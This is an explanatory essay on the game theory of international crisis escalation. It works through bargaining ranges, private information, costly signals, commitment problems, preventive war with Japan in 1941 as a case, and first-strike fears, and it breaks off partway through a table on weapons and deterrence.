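# Game Theory of Crisis Escalation: How Fear for Survival Changes What States Do

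## What is an international crisis, and why does war need explaining?

An international crisis is a confrontation in which at least one state sees a high risk of war and has limited time to respond. The standard example is July 1914. Austria-Hungary, with German support, moved against Serbia, and Russia warned that it would not tolerate this. By early August, most of the great powers of Europe were at war. In a crisis, states make demands and back them with threats of force. Slantchev (2004) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that these threats do little to persuade an opponent until they are accompanied by some show of force.

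Escalation is any step that raises the stakes, the level of force or the risk of war, such as a public ultimatum, a call-up of reserves, a blockade or a first shot. Some crises also involve an existential threat, which is a threat to a state's survival as an independent state. A government that faces such a threat, or thinks it does, may take steps that look reckless from outside. Political scientists have long asked whether those steps can still be reasonable. One of their main tools is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

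### One dispute between two states

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory whose total value is 1, so a share of 0.3 means 30 percent of it. The states are the players. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Here, it is the share the player ends up with. A belief is the probability a player assigns to something it cannot observe, such as whether the other side's army is strong. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

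War, in this model, is a lottery with an entry fee. A wins with probability p, and B wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, whoever wins. The set-up is the one that Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), uses, and in it the winner takes everything and eliminates the loser. A's expected payoff from war is therefore

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − d),

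and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). Now let p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Each state can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. The two expectations add up to 0.8, but the territory is worth 1 as long as nobody fights over it. Every division that gives both sides at least 0.4 does as well as war for each of them, and every division strictly inside those limits does better. A can get anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to B. This set of peaceful settlements that every side prefers to fighting is the bargaining range.

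The range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so its width is always d, the fraction that war would destroy. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.64 and 0.84 and stays just as wide. A settlement therefore exists whatever the two sides' relative strength, which only affects who gets the better terms.

As an example of an equilibrium, suppose p is again 0.5, A starts with only 0.1 of the territory, and B makes a single offer that A can accept or answer with war. A is dissatisfied because it expects 0.4 from war. B offers exactly 0.4, and A accepts because it could get no more by fighting. B keeps 0.6 and has no reason to change its offer, since a lower one would lead to a war worth only 0.4 to B, and a higher one would give up more territory than necessary. B has made a large concession but still prefers it to fighting.

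Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved a general version of this result. The proof needs three assumptions: there is some true probability that one side would win, the states do not like gambling for such stakes, and they can divide the thing in dispute finely enough. None of these looks especially demanding. War wastes resources, and both sides know this beforehand. The puzzle is why they fight anyway when a settlement that would avoid the waste is available.

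Two common explanations for war do not show why both states would pass up a better deal. One is that no world government stops states from using force, and the other is that each side expected to gain from the war. *Causes of War*, a university lecture (Slantchev 2005), gives an example in which two states fight over territory worth $10 billion. One expects a net gain of $4.5 billion from war and the other $2.5 billion. Both would profit, but peace would leave them another $3 billion to share.

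Fearon deliberately left out leaders who reason badly and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while their citizens bear the losses, though he thought both were important in practice. But if war can happen even between states that reason well and bear their own losses, better judgment alone will not abolish it. He found two main ways such states can end up at war.

### Private information and the motive to mislead

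Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not. Suppose only A knows whether its army is strong or weak, and B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is strong. If the army is strong, A wins a war with probability 0.5 and needs 0.4 to stay at peace. If it is weak, A wins with probability 0.25 and needs only 0.2.

If B offers 0.4, either kind of A accepts and B keeps 0.6. If B offers 0.2, there is a 70 percent chance that A is weak and accepts, which leaves B with 0.8, and a 30 percent chance that A is strong and fights, which leaves B with an expected 0.4. On average, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 to B. That is more than 0.6, so B makes the low offer, knowingly accepting a 30 percent risk of war for the chance of a better bargain.

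In the same example, B has only its estimate of A's strength to act on, so the risk of war depends on that estimate. The gamble is worth taking only if B puts the chance of a strong army below 50 percent. If B had put the chance at 60 percent, it would have offered 0.4, and there would have been no war whether A's army was strong or weak.

States can go to war even when they agree about their relative strength. In a second version of Slantchev's dispute, both states agree that A has a 65 percent chance of winning, but A does not know whether war would cost B $1 billion or $4 billion. A thinks the lower figure is 30 percent likely, so its best option is to demand the whole territory. That demand is worth $8.35 billion to A on average, compared with $7.5 billion for the largest demand that B is certain to accept. This example counts against the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars usually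 begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Such disagreement can also lead to war. If A and B each believe they have a 65 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 0.52 of the territory, so no division satisfies both.

B gains nothing by asking A whether it is strong, because a weak A would also say yes. In Fearon's model, if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the side making the demand will demand the same thing whatever it hears, at least if it does not choose its demands at random. The announcement therefore leaves the risk of war unchanged.

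The July crisis of 1914 fits this pattern well. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already discounted such a warning. Three days earlier its foreign secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also concealed how firmly he supported Austria, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may not have grasped the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July, when backing down had already become harder.

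His other case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not use it to change the Russians' minds. They would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

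Fearon himself identifies a weakness in this argument. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders should sometimes infer from an opponent's firmness that their own chances of winning are lower. He knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis. Leaders do often revise their views of an opponent's *willingness* to fight, so the evidence is stronger for private information about resolve than about military power.

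Powell also objects that the usual models imply states that knew everything about each other would never fight, yet Britain in 1939 became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Long civil wars are also hard for these models to explain. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, which seems longer than the two sides would need to learn each other's strength. Wars between states fit the models better, since Slantchev puts their median length at under six months.

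### Signals that cost something

To show its resolve, a state needs to do something that a less resolved state would be unwilling to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. With sunk costs, the state spends money up front that it cannot recover, whatever happens next. With tied hands, the state loses nothing if the rival gives way, but it ensures that it will suffer if it backs down itself. The usual example is a leader who makes a public vow that voters will punish him for breaking.

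Tying hands is dangerous because it proves a leader's resolve by changing what he would do. In the earlier dispute, each side would settle for 0.4. Suppose A's leader vows to accept no less than 0.55, and breaking the vow would do him political damage worth 0.2. Accepting 0.5 would now leave him with 0.3, less than the 0.4 he expects from war, so his threat to fight is genuine. The bargaining range has shrunk to between 0.55 and 0.6, which is good for A if B has done nothing similar. But if B's leader has made the same vow, the two need 1.1 between them and there is only 1 to divide, so although both have shown that they are serious, no settlement is left that both prefer to war.

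The same tension appears in a more general form in Fearon's 1997 model, where leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

Mobilization, the preparation of armed forces for war, costs money whether or not war follows. It also raises the chance of victory, which makes fighting more attractive. In Slantchev's model of military coercion, two states can each mobilize enough to be willing to fight but not enough to make the other give in. Uncertainty leads them into that position, but by the time they fight, they may have nothing important left to learn.

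Signals work partly like this on real people. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible only when the costs were high. Costs that the sender can recover by carrying out the threat made it more credible even when they were small.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) makes the more basic objection that states mostly avoid tying their hands, because they fear being unable to stay out of the wrong war. They prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to back down. He argues that all alliances since 1945 contain language that allows their members to stay out. He allows for exceptions, and his evidence comes mainly from the nuclear age, so it does not settle what happened in 1914. If he is right, the double vow described above is rarer than the attention it gets would suggest. His objection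 applies less to Slantchev's route to war, since a state that mobilizes may remain legally and politically free to back down and still come to prefer fighting.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second main answer is the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Courts enforce agreements within a country, but there is often nobody to enforce them between states.

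People often confuse preventive war with preemptive attack, both of which can happen because states cannot make credible promises. A state starts a preventive war because it expects its relative power to fall later. It may see no immediate danger, but it fears its position some years from now, because a rising state cannot credibly promise restraint once it is strong. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack, perhaps within days, and it wants to strike first. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, neither side can credibly promise to hold back.

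A concession can create the same problem when the thing conceded is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to promise credibly that he wouldn't may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

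Fearon also considered a third explanation, that some stakes can't be divided, but found it less compelling. Only one prince can sit on a throne, for example, and a dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually pay compensation or bring another issue into the bargain. When they don't, Fearon suspects the reason is more often domestic politics than the nature of the stakes.

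Powell went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose the territory must go entirely to A or entirely to B. War gives it to A with probability 0.5 and destroys a fifth of its value. A coin toss gives it to A with the same probability and destroys nothing. Each side expects 0.5 from the toss and only 0.4 from war, so both should prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss still has an army and may use it. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. By this argument, indivisible stakes are not a separate entry on Fearon's list, which leaves two.

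### Danger to a state and danger to humanity

In the basic model, the loser of a war ceases to exist, but there is still a bargaining range, so an existential threat alone is not enough to make war rational. The model gives elimination a payoff of 0, no worse than losing the territory. If a government ranks elimination far lower, as a real one might, and everything else stays the same, war becomes less attractive and the bargaining range widens. Fear for survival must therefore lead to war through something else, such as a shift in power or doubt about the other side's intentions.

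When one state destroys another, the survivor may gain, but a nuclear war on the largest scale would threaten humanity and might leave no winner. In the model, d is then 1, so war is worth 0 to both sides and any division of the territory that gives each of them something is better. This makes the bargaining range as wide as possible, but the threat to fight is very hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicide. Reiter traces the interest in tied hands to this difficulty, which the United States faced after 1945 when it wanted to protect distant allies with nuclear weapons.

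Leaders have to estimate all of these quantities, including p and d, and they bargain on those estimates even when they are badly wrong. In 1904 the Tsar's government refused real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan did attack, and Russia was defeated. Beliefs about the other side's beliefs also matter. On 26 July 1914 Bethmann Hollweg told his assistant that German mobilization meant war, but that he feared France and Britain might take it for a bluff and promise Russia their support.

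## Why would a state that expects to grow weaker attack now?

A state may prefer a preventive war now if it expects its rival to demand much more in later rounds of bargaining. Two states that divide a territory once and for all can always do better by agreeing than by fighting, but real rivals bargain repeatedly, and their relative strength changes between rounds.

### War now or a worse peace later

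Suppose the territory yields benefits worth 1 every year, and A and B bargain over them each year. Both give next year's benefits a weight of δ, slightly less than the weight of 1 they give this year's. With δ = 0.95, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.95 now, and a benefit of 1 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20.

State A is rising and state B is declining. A wins with probability p if they fight this year and p + Δ if they fight in any later year. The winner takes the whole stream of benefits, but fighting destroys a fraction d of it. Both states know all this, including that the shift is coming, though real governments often do not. Fearon set out the basic model. This section uses Powell's version, in which B makes an offer each year and A either accepts it or fights.

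If B attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p, so it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

To put a value on peace, B has to work out what it could keep once A is strong. From the second year on, A could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) of each year's benefits by fighting, so B must offer at least that much. Call this share x*. B then keeps 1 − x* every year. In the first year, the most B can have is everything, which is worth 1. The best peace available to B is therefore worth

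1 + δ(1 − x*)/(1 − δ), where x* = (p + Δ)(1 − d).

Let p = 0.4, d = 0.2, δ = 0.95 and Δ = 0.3, so that A's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 70 percent. War now gives B 0.6 × 0.8/0.05 = 9.6. If B waits, A will need 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each year's benefits and B will keep 0.44. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.95 × 0.44/0.05 = 9.36, so B attacks.

A would make further concessions to prevent this. Peace would leave it with 20 − 9.36 = 10.64, compared with the 6.4 it expects from war, and B would need only 0.24 more to accept peace. But A already gives up everything it has in the first year, so any further concession would have to come later, when A will be strong enough to refuse to make it. The same problem rules out an equal split. Half of the benefits every year would be worth 10 to each side, more than either expects from war. But from the second year on, A could get 0.56 a year by fighting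 and would no longer settle for 0.5.

With a smaller shift, Δ = 0.2, B would keep 0.52 in later years, so peace would be worth 10.88 and B would not attack. Impatience also makes peace more attractive to B. With δ = 0.9 and Δ back at 0.3, peace is worth 4.96 to B and war 4.8, because B gives less weight to the poor years that follow the one year in which it has everything.

For very patient states, that one good year hardly matters. Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − δ and letting δ approach 1 leaves B with a comparison between (1 − p)(1 − d) a year from war and 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year from peace. The terms containing p cancel, and B attacks if

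Δ(1 − d) > d.

In other words, B attacks if it would lose more by delaying the war than the war would destroy. When d is 0.2, the shift has to be larger than 0.25. B may attack even if A never overtakes it. If A's chance of winning rises only from 0.2 to 0.5, and δ is again 0.95, war is worth 12.8 to B and peace 12.4. The political scientist Jack Levy likewise argues that even a limited shift can erode the stronger state's bargaining position enough to trigger military action.

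These thresholds depend on who makes the offers in later bargaining. Powell lets B make them, so B keeps everything that peace saves. In Fearon's original version, A makes the demands and leaves B no better off than if it fought. The previously safe shift of 0.2 then leads to war, because B would keep only 0.32 a year and peace would be worth 7.08 to B. A shift of 0.04 would be enough to cause war.

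Fearon also treats war as having a fixed, one-time cost, which is c for B. B then attacks if δ(p + Δ) − p is greater than c(1 − δ)². For patient states the right-hand side is close to zero, so nearly any decline would lead to war. That makes war look far too easy to start, and a cost that grows with the stakes seems more realistic.

### Fear of the later peace

A declining state, B, attacks now because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival, A, is stronger, as Fearon points out. In the model, A never attacks B later, because once A is strong it can get what it wants by asking. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it considerable leverage over the oil-dependent American economy. Similarly, in 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared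 what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans even if it never attacked them.

A government in this position may still fear for its state's survival, since a much stronger rival could demand terms that end its independence. But the argument holds even without such extreme demands or any hostile or hidden motives. B also has a commitment problem, because in the second year it would rather accept worse terms than fight. If it could bind itself to fight then, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to attack in the first year.

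### When shifts in power cause war

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if what the rising side could secure by force increases from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by force today.

In the example with δ = 0.95, the whole stream is worth 20, and war now would give A 6.4 and B 9.6, leaving a surplus of 4. If Δ is 0.3, A could secure 11.2 by fighting next year, which is worth 10.64 today. That is 4.24 more than A would get from war now, which exceeds the surplus, so B attacks. If Δ is 0.2, the increase is only 2.72 and peace holds. Powell finds the same logic in models of coups and long civil wars, where a temporarily weak side cannot promise to keep making concessions once it has recovered.

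The condition also shows why giving up strategic territory does not always lead to war. Fearon found that if each small piece of land shifts the balance only slightly, one state can keep making demands that the other would rather accept than fight over. War can break out only if some concession changes the military balance abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, that change must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 percentage points when d is 0.2.

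The condition looks only one period ahead, but Krainin (2015) showed that slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist for long enough. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in three yearly steps of 0.1, and δ is 0.99. A single step would not lead to war, but B knows that two more will follow. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most everything for three years and 0.44 a year after that, which is worth about 45.7 in total. War now is worth 48, so B attacks before the first step.

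Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. A state whose decline is still far off can enjoy good terms for years, then attack as the decline approaches. This finding connects the bargaining model with power transition theory, an older school of thought that traces major wars to long-term changes in national power.

Waiting can also be expensive for a state that isn't losing strength, because it must pay every year to deter an attack. Suppose a state holds half of the territory and must spend 0.15 a year on defending it, which leaves it with 0.35. If it has an even chance of winning a war and d is 0.2, it would expect 0.4 from fighting. Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, who thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried that if it had to do so indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead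 to some form of dictatorship.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States is a hard test for the model, because Japan was far weaker in industry and resources. By the summer of 1941, it had been fighting in China for four years. In July, its troops began to occupy southern French Indochina. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar Japanese account written partly from the navy's standpoint, the United States and Britain froze Japanese assets on 26 July. The United States then stopped selling Japan aviation fuel and extended the embargo to other goods in August. Time magazine reported that year that Japan imported 93 percent of its oil.

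The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (29 July 1941) estimated how soon military operations would require new supplies. Light oil would last about ten days, heavy oil six weeks and aviation fuel between one and five months. The estimates left out stocks the armed forces already held, so they do not show when ships and planes would have run out of fuel. Even so, the board concluded that if other countries cut off trade, Japan would have to seize these materials by force within those periods.

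On 6 September 1941, Nagano, the chief of the Naval General Staff, warned a conference attended by the Emperor that Japan's oil stocks were shrinking daily and that the United States was rearming very quickly. He thought Japan would find American forces difficult to oppose by the second half of 1942 (Nagano, 1941, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*). The conference set a deadline of about early October for diplomacy.

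Between 23 and 30 October, civilian and military leaders reviewed the plan. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941) records that air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by just over 10 percent in two months. About 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya every month. The leaders thought diplomatic conditions would favor a war starting in March 1942, but their military planners believed an offensive would be impossible by then. They set early December as the latest date for starting the war.

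All this is good evidence that Japan's leaders expected a large and rapid shift in power and that the shift affected when they attacked. It is a less reliable record of their exact words, because Japanese officers reconstructed many wartime documents from memory after the originals were lost.

The leaders also wanted a settlement that would stop the shift. In September, their minimum demands included renewed trade, an end to the strengthening of American and British military facilities in the Far East, and an end to both countries' help for China. In return, they offered to respect the neutrality of the Philippines and to leave Indochina after a fair peace in the region. Even if the United States had accepted, it could have cut off Japan's oil again after finishing its own rearmament. The Americans had reason for doubt too, because any oil they sold could have fueled further Japanese attacks.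 *The 7th Imperial Conference*, from JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, recounts that Japan approved two more proposals on 5 November. Japan held back the one with greater concessions in case the United States rejected the other.

The leaders' own estimates of victory fit the model less well. The army was fully confident about the opening campaign, and the navy was also confident. But Nagano admitted that Japan could neither conquer the United States nor break its will to fight, and he expected a long war, the kind Japan least wanted. The October review again found no way to force an American surrender. Success would depend on Japan's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

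A state cannot lose more than its whole chance of winning, so in the patient version of the model, B attacks only if its present chance is greater than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. The chance must be more than 25 percent if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and more than 50 percent if it destroys a third. None of the leaders put a number on Japan's chances in a long war. They may have thought the chance was high enough if "winning" meant keeping Southeast Asia until the Americans grew tired of fighting, but almost certainly not if it meant defeating the United States. The shift in power explains why Japan attacked in December much better than why it was willing to fight at all.

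The United States also departed from the model, in which the rising state makes large concessions early to stay at peace until it is strong. On 3 September it asked Japan to respect other countries' territory and not to disturb the status quo in the Pacific. By October, Japanese leaders believed that Washington would approve no agreement unless they withdrew from China and Indochina. Washington may have underestimated the risk of an attack, in which case private information was part of the problem, or it may have thought that concessions would only make Japan more dangerous.

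### Politics in Tokyo and misjudgment

Another explanation is that Japan's leaders could not agree among themselves on the concessions that peace required. In July, Navy Minister Oikawa agreed to stay in the cabinet only if it completed preparations for war with Britain and the United States. According to JACAR, Foreign Minister Toyoda said at a meeting on 12 October that there was still room for an agreement with the United States. War Minister Tojo opposed withdrawing from China. Both men faced the same shrinking oil stocks, so the shift in power alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Tojo became prime minister later that month.

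In Powell's model of this kind of politics, winning a war makes the governing faction more likely to stay in power. Suppose its state has an even chance of winning and d is 0.2. Whichever faction is in power gets 80 percent of what the state has, and its rivals get the rest. The governing faction has a 40 percent chance of staying in power if it settles and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins.

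A settlement that gives the state a share x is then worth 0.44x to the faction, while war is worth 0.296. The faction therefore needs a share of at least 0.67, but the other state will concede no more than 0.6. War follows even though each state as a whole would be better off at peace. Time reported that three Japanese cabinets had fallen over foreign policy in four years of war. This suggests that leaders could lose their positions over an unpopular settlement, but it does not show that Tojo expected a victory to protect his own.

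There is also direct evidence of misjudgment. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, Japan's leaders seem to have put the chance that the United States would break off economic relations at fifty percent or less before the embargo. They went ahead with the occupation of southern Indochina, and the embargo followed. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, the navy's planners had finished only an "extremely rough" study of how to fight the United States and Britain as late as March 1941.

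In the October review, Japan's leaders also expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union. They thought this, together with a successful German campaign against Britain, might bring peace in Europe. Since Japan had no plan for forcing the United States to surrender, its hopes in a long war depended partly on German success. The German advance stalled outside Moscow in early December, just as Japan attacked.

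## Why might two states that both prefer peace strike each other first?

Japan's leaders in 1941 feared a decline that would take months. When the side that attacks first gains an advantage, a state may fear losing its chance within days or hours, even if its long-term strength is steady. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather leave him alone than face him in a gunfight. Both would gain from a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the other to keep it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing cheats, but a gunslinger can't punish the other for breaking the truce if he is killed when it is broken.

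### How first-strike advantage shrinks the bargaining range

First-strike advantage is the gain in the chance of winning that comes from attacking first. In Powell's version of the dispute over a territory worth 1, A wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if B attacks, so f is half the advantage. A will leave a division alone only if its share is worth at least what it could expect from attacking, (p + f)(1 − d). B makes the same calculation. The shares for A that keep both sides at peace therefore run from

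(p + f)(1 − d) to (p − f)(1 − d) + d.

Let p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. With no first-strike advantage, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, as before. If f = 0.1, whichever side attacks first wins 60 percent of the time, and the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. If f = 0.15, each side needs at least 0.52 to hold back. Together they need 1.04, but there is only 1 to divide, so the range is empty.

In general, the range is empty when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. This is the condition for preventive war between patient states, with 2f in place of Δ. When d is 0.2, the threshold for 2f is again 25 percentage points. Powell explains that the conditions match because a state that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts the balance of power against it by 2f.

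Both states would prefer some settlements to war. If both attack at once, each expects a payoff of 0.4, while an equal split would give each 0.5. But either could expect 0.52 by breaking the agreement and striking first, so they would need an outside authority to enforce it.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often make one side want to attack no matter how the dispute is settled. European leaders in July 1914 apparently thought it hugely important to strike first, but he finds none of them arguing that every settlement would leave one side wanting to attack. Their countries had the same weapons before July and were at peace. Leaders became concerned about first-strike advantages only late in the crisis, and they also saw political disadvantages in striking first.

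Fearon thinks a narrow range more often makes other causes of war worse. In the earlier example of tied hands, A's leader vowed to accept no less than 0.55, which still left room for a deal. If f is 0.1, B will concede no more than 0.52, so the same vow leads to war. He suggests that something similar happened in 1914, when a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides.

"Offensive advantage" can also mean other things. It may mean that attacking costs less than defending, which narrows the range but does not create the gunslingers' problem. It may also mean that wars end more often in total victory or total defeat, which can widen the range by making war less attractive to states that care most about survival.

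### Attack as a response to fear

Suppose the two states have split the territory equally and f is 0.15. If the rival waits, attacking is worth 0.52 and peace is worth 0.5. If the rival attacks, attacking is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.28. Each state does better by attacking whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

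If f is 0.1, attacking a rival that waits is worth only 0.48, so each side would rather keep the peace. But if the rival attacks, attacking (0.4) is still better than waiting (0.32). Each side now attacks only if it fears the rival will attack, a situation known as a stag hunt.

How much fear is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each state and striking a rival that waits is worth 8. A state that is struck while waiting gets −20, and if both strike, each gets −5. Let q be the chance that the rival will attack. Then

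waiting is worth 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q, and

attacking is worth 8(1 − q) − 5q = 8 − 13q.

Attacking is better once q, the chance that the rival attacks, exceeds 2/17, or about 12 percent. A state that sees an 85 percent chance of its rival keeping the peace should still strike. The threshold is low because striking a peaceful rival lowers a state's payoff by only 2, while waiting when the rival attacks lowers it by 15. It would be even lower if being attacked first meant the end of the state.

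In the same calculation for the divided territory, a larger first-strike advantage lowers the fear needed for war. If f is 0.05, a state should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 percent. If f is 0.1, the threshold is 20 percent. The threshold reaches zero when f is 0.125, and above that attacking is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to wait.

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both sides wait and one in which both attack. Fearon thinks it farfetched that two governments would both attack if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that each side wants the other to wait even if it plans to attack, so a state planning a surprise attack would promise peace as readily as one that intended to keep its promise.

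### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. It seems that a small initial fear could reinforce itself until one of them fires.

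Schelling at first could not derive this spiral from rational choice. He gave each player a small chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or a preference that the other side had misread. Both players know these chances. In the game above, suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake. That is below the 12 percent threshold, so neither attacks deliberately, and because both know this, the risk stays at 5 percent. If B's chance is 15 percent, A should attack in self-defense. B expects this and attacks too. The risk therefore either stays at its original level or rises straight to certainty, and further rounds of "he thinks that I think" do not change it.

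He got a true spiral by making the players respond to danger by degrees, rather than choose once and for all between shooting and waiting. As a nervous homeowner becomes more frightened, he becomes more likely to shoot, and this frightens the burglar.

Rational governments can behave similarly if their warning systems are imperfect. A government that fears attack may order its forces to respond on weaker evidence, which makes them less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war over a false alarm, such as a bird mistaken for a bomber. Suppose each side's chance of attacking through a false alarm is 2 percent plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances settle at 4 percent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20 percent, which is enough to justify a deliberate attack in the game above. If each side adds all of the other's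 chance, both chances keep rising without settling.

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though each side would gain by striking first if war came. He concluded that the usual reasoning about crises overemphasizes first-strike advantage, which is only one of several factors that determine their stability. Fearon reads him as denying that reciprocal fear can drive rational adversaries to war. This objection is strong against the simple stag hunt, because if both states know that both prefer peace, neither has an obvious reason to think the other is more than 12 percent likely to attack.

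### Fear when each side's motives are private

Real governments do not know each other's payoffs this well. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how a small doubt about those payoffs can grow. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to buy weapons, not whether to start a war. Each knows how averse it is to arming, whether for financial, political or moral reasons, but not how averse the other is.

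Suppose a government loses 10 if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and gains 0.4 if it alone arms. Its cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only a government whose cost is below 0.4 will arm whatever its rival does, and the chance of meeting one is 5 percent. But a 5 percent risk makes arming worth

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88,

so every government with a cost below 0.88 will arm as well. That is 11 percent of the possible governments. An 11 percent risk brings in more of them, and the share rises to 18 percent, then 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82. The next step takes in everyone. Both governments arm for certain, even though each very probably would have preferred that neither did.

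The spiral needs enough governments at each level of cost to draw in those at the next. If nearly all governments apart from the aggressive 5 percent had costs above 4, the first step would persuade almost none of them to arm, because arming would still be worth only about 0.88. Baliga and Sjöström show that the spiral also needs doubt on both sides and cannot start if everybody knows one government's preferences. This qualifies Powell's objection, because rational states may spiral, but only if they are unsure enough about each other.

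In this model, unlike in Fearon's, talk can help even though governments give up nothing by talking. If the most aggressive governments are rare enough, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. The most aggressive and the most peaceful governments both send a friendly message, because both want the rival to stay unarmed. Moderately tough governments send a hostile one. Neither side arms if both messages are hostile, but both arm if only one is. Moderately tough governments care most about matching the rival, and after a hostile message they know what the rival will do.

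After two friendly messages, each government knows that its rival is not moderately tough. Moderately tough governments would have armed out of fear of the few aggressive ones, and peaceful governments would then have armed out of fear of both. Without that spiral, peaceful governments can risk staying unarmed. A few will regret it, because aggressive governments can send friendly messages too. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

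They also note that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system, and that it would not help if first-strike advantage were so large that a state would attack even a rival it expected to wait. A later model, in *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), further limits when spirals can occur. One side's aggression encourages aggression by the other only if conflict would do fairly little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression makes the other side more cautious.

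### When weapons deter and when they destabilize

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) model two groups that choose in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as it is worth more than attacking a peaceful rival. How much a group would lose if it were attacked while peaceful does not matter, because neither group expects an attack.

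Suppose each state has its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of the value of peace, and attacks if that estimate is low enough. A state whose estimate is exactly at the threshold thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it puts the chance of being attacked at about one half. Peace therefore lasts only if a state would still wait when it thought there was an even chance of attack. For two equal states, this means each must lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than it gains by attacking a hostile one.

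The game with the 12 percent threshold fails this test because the loss is 2 and the gain is 15. For the equally divided territory, the test halves the largest first-strike advantage f at which the states can stay at peace, from 0.125 to 0.0625, even if the errors in the two sides' estimates are tiny.

More weapons can help or harm peace in this model because they make every kind of war worse, some more than others. In this invented example, peace is always worth 10.

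| Weapons on both sides | Strike a waiting rival | Both strike | Be struck while waiting | Loss from striking a peaceful rival | Gain from striking a hostile rival | Does peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
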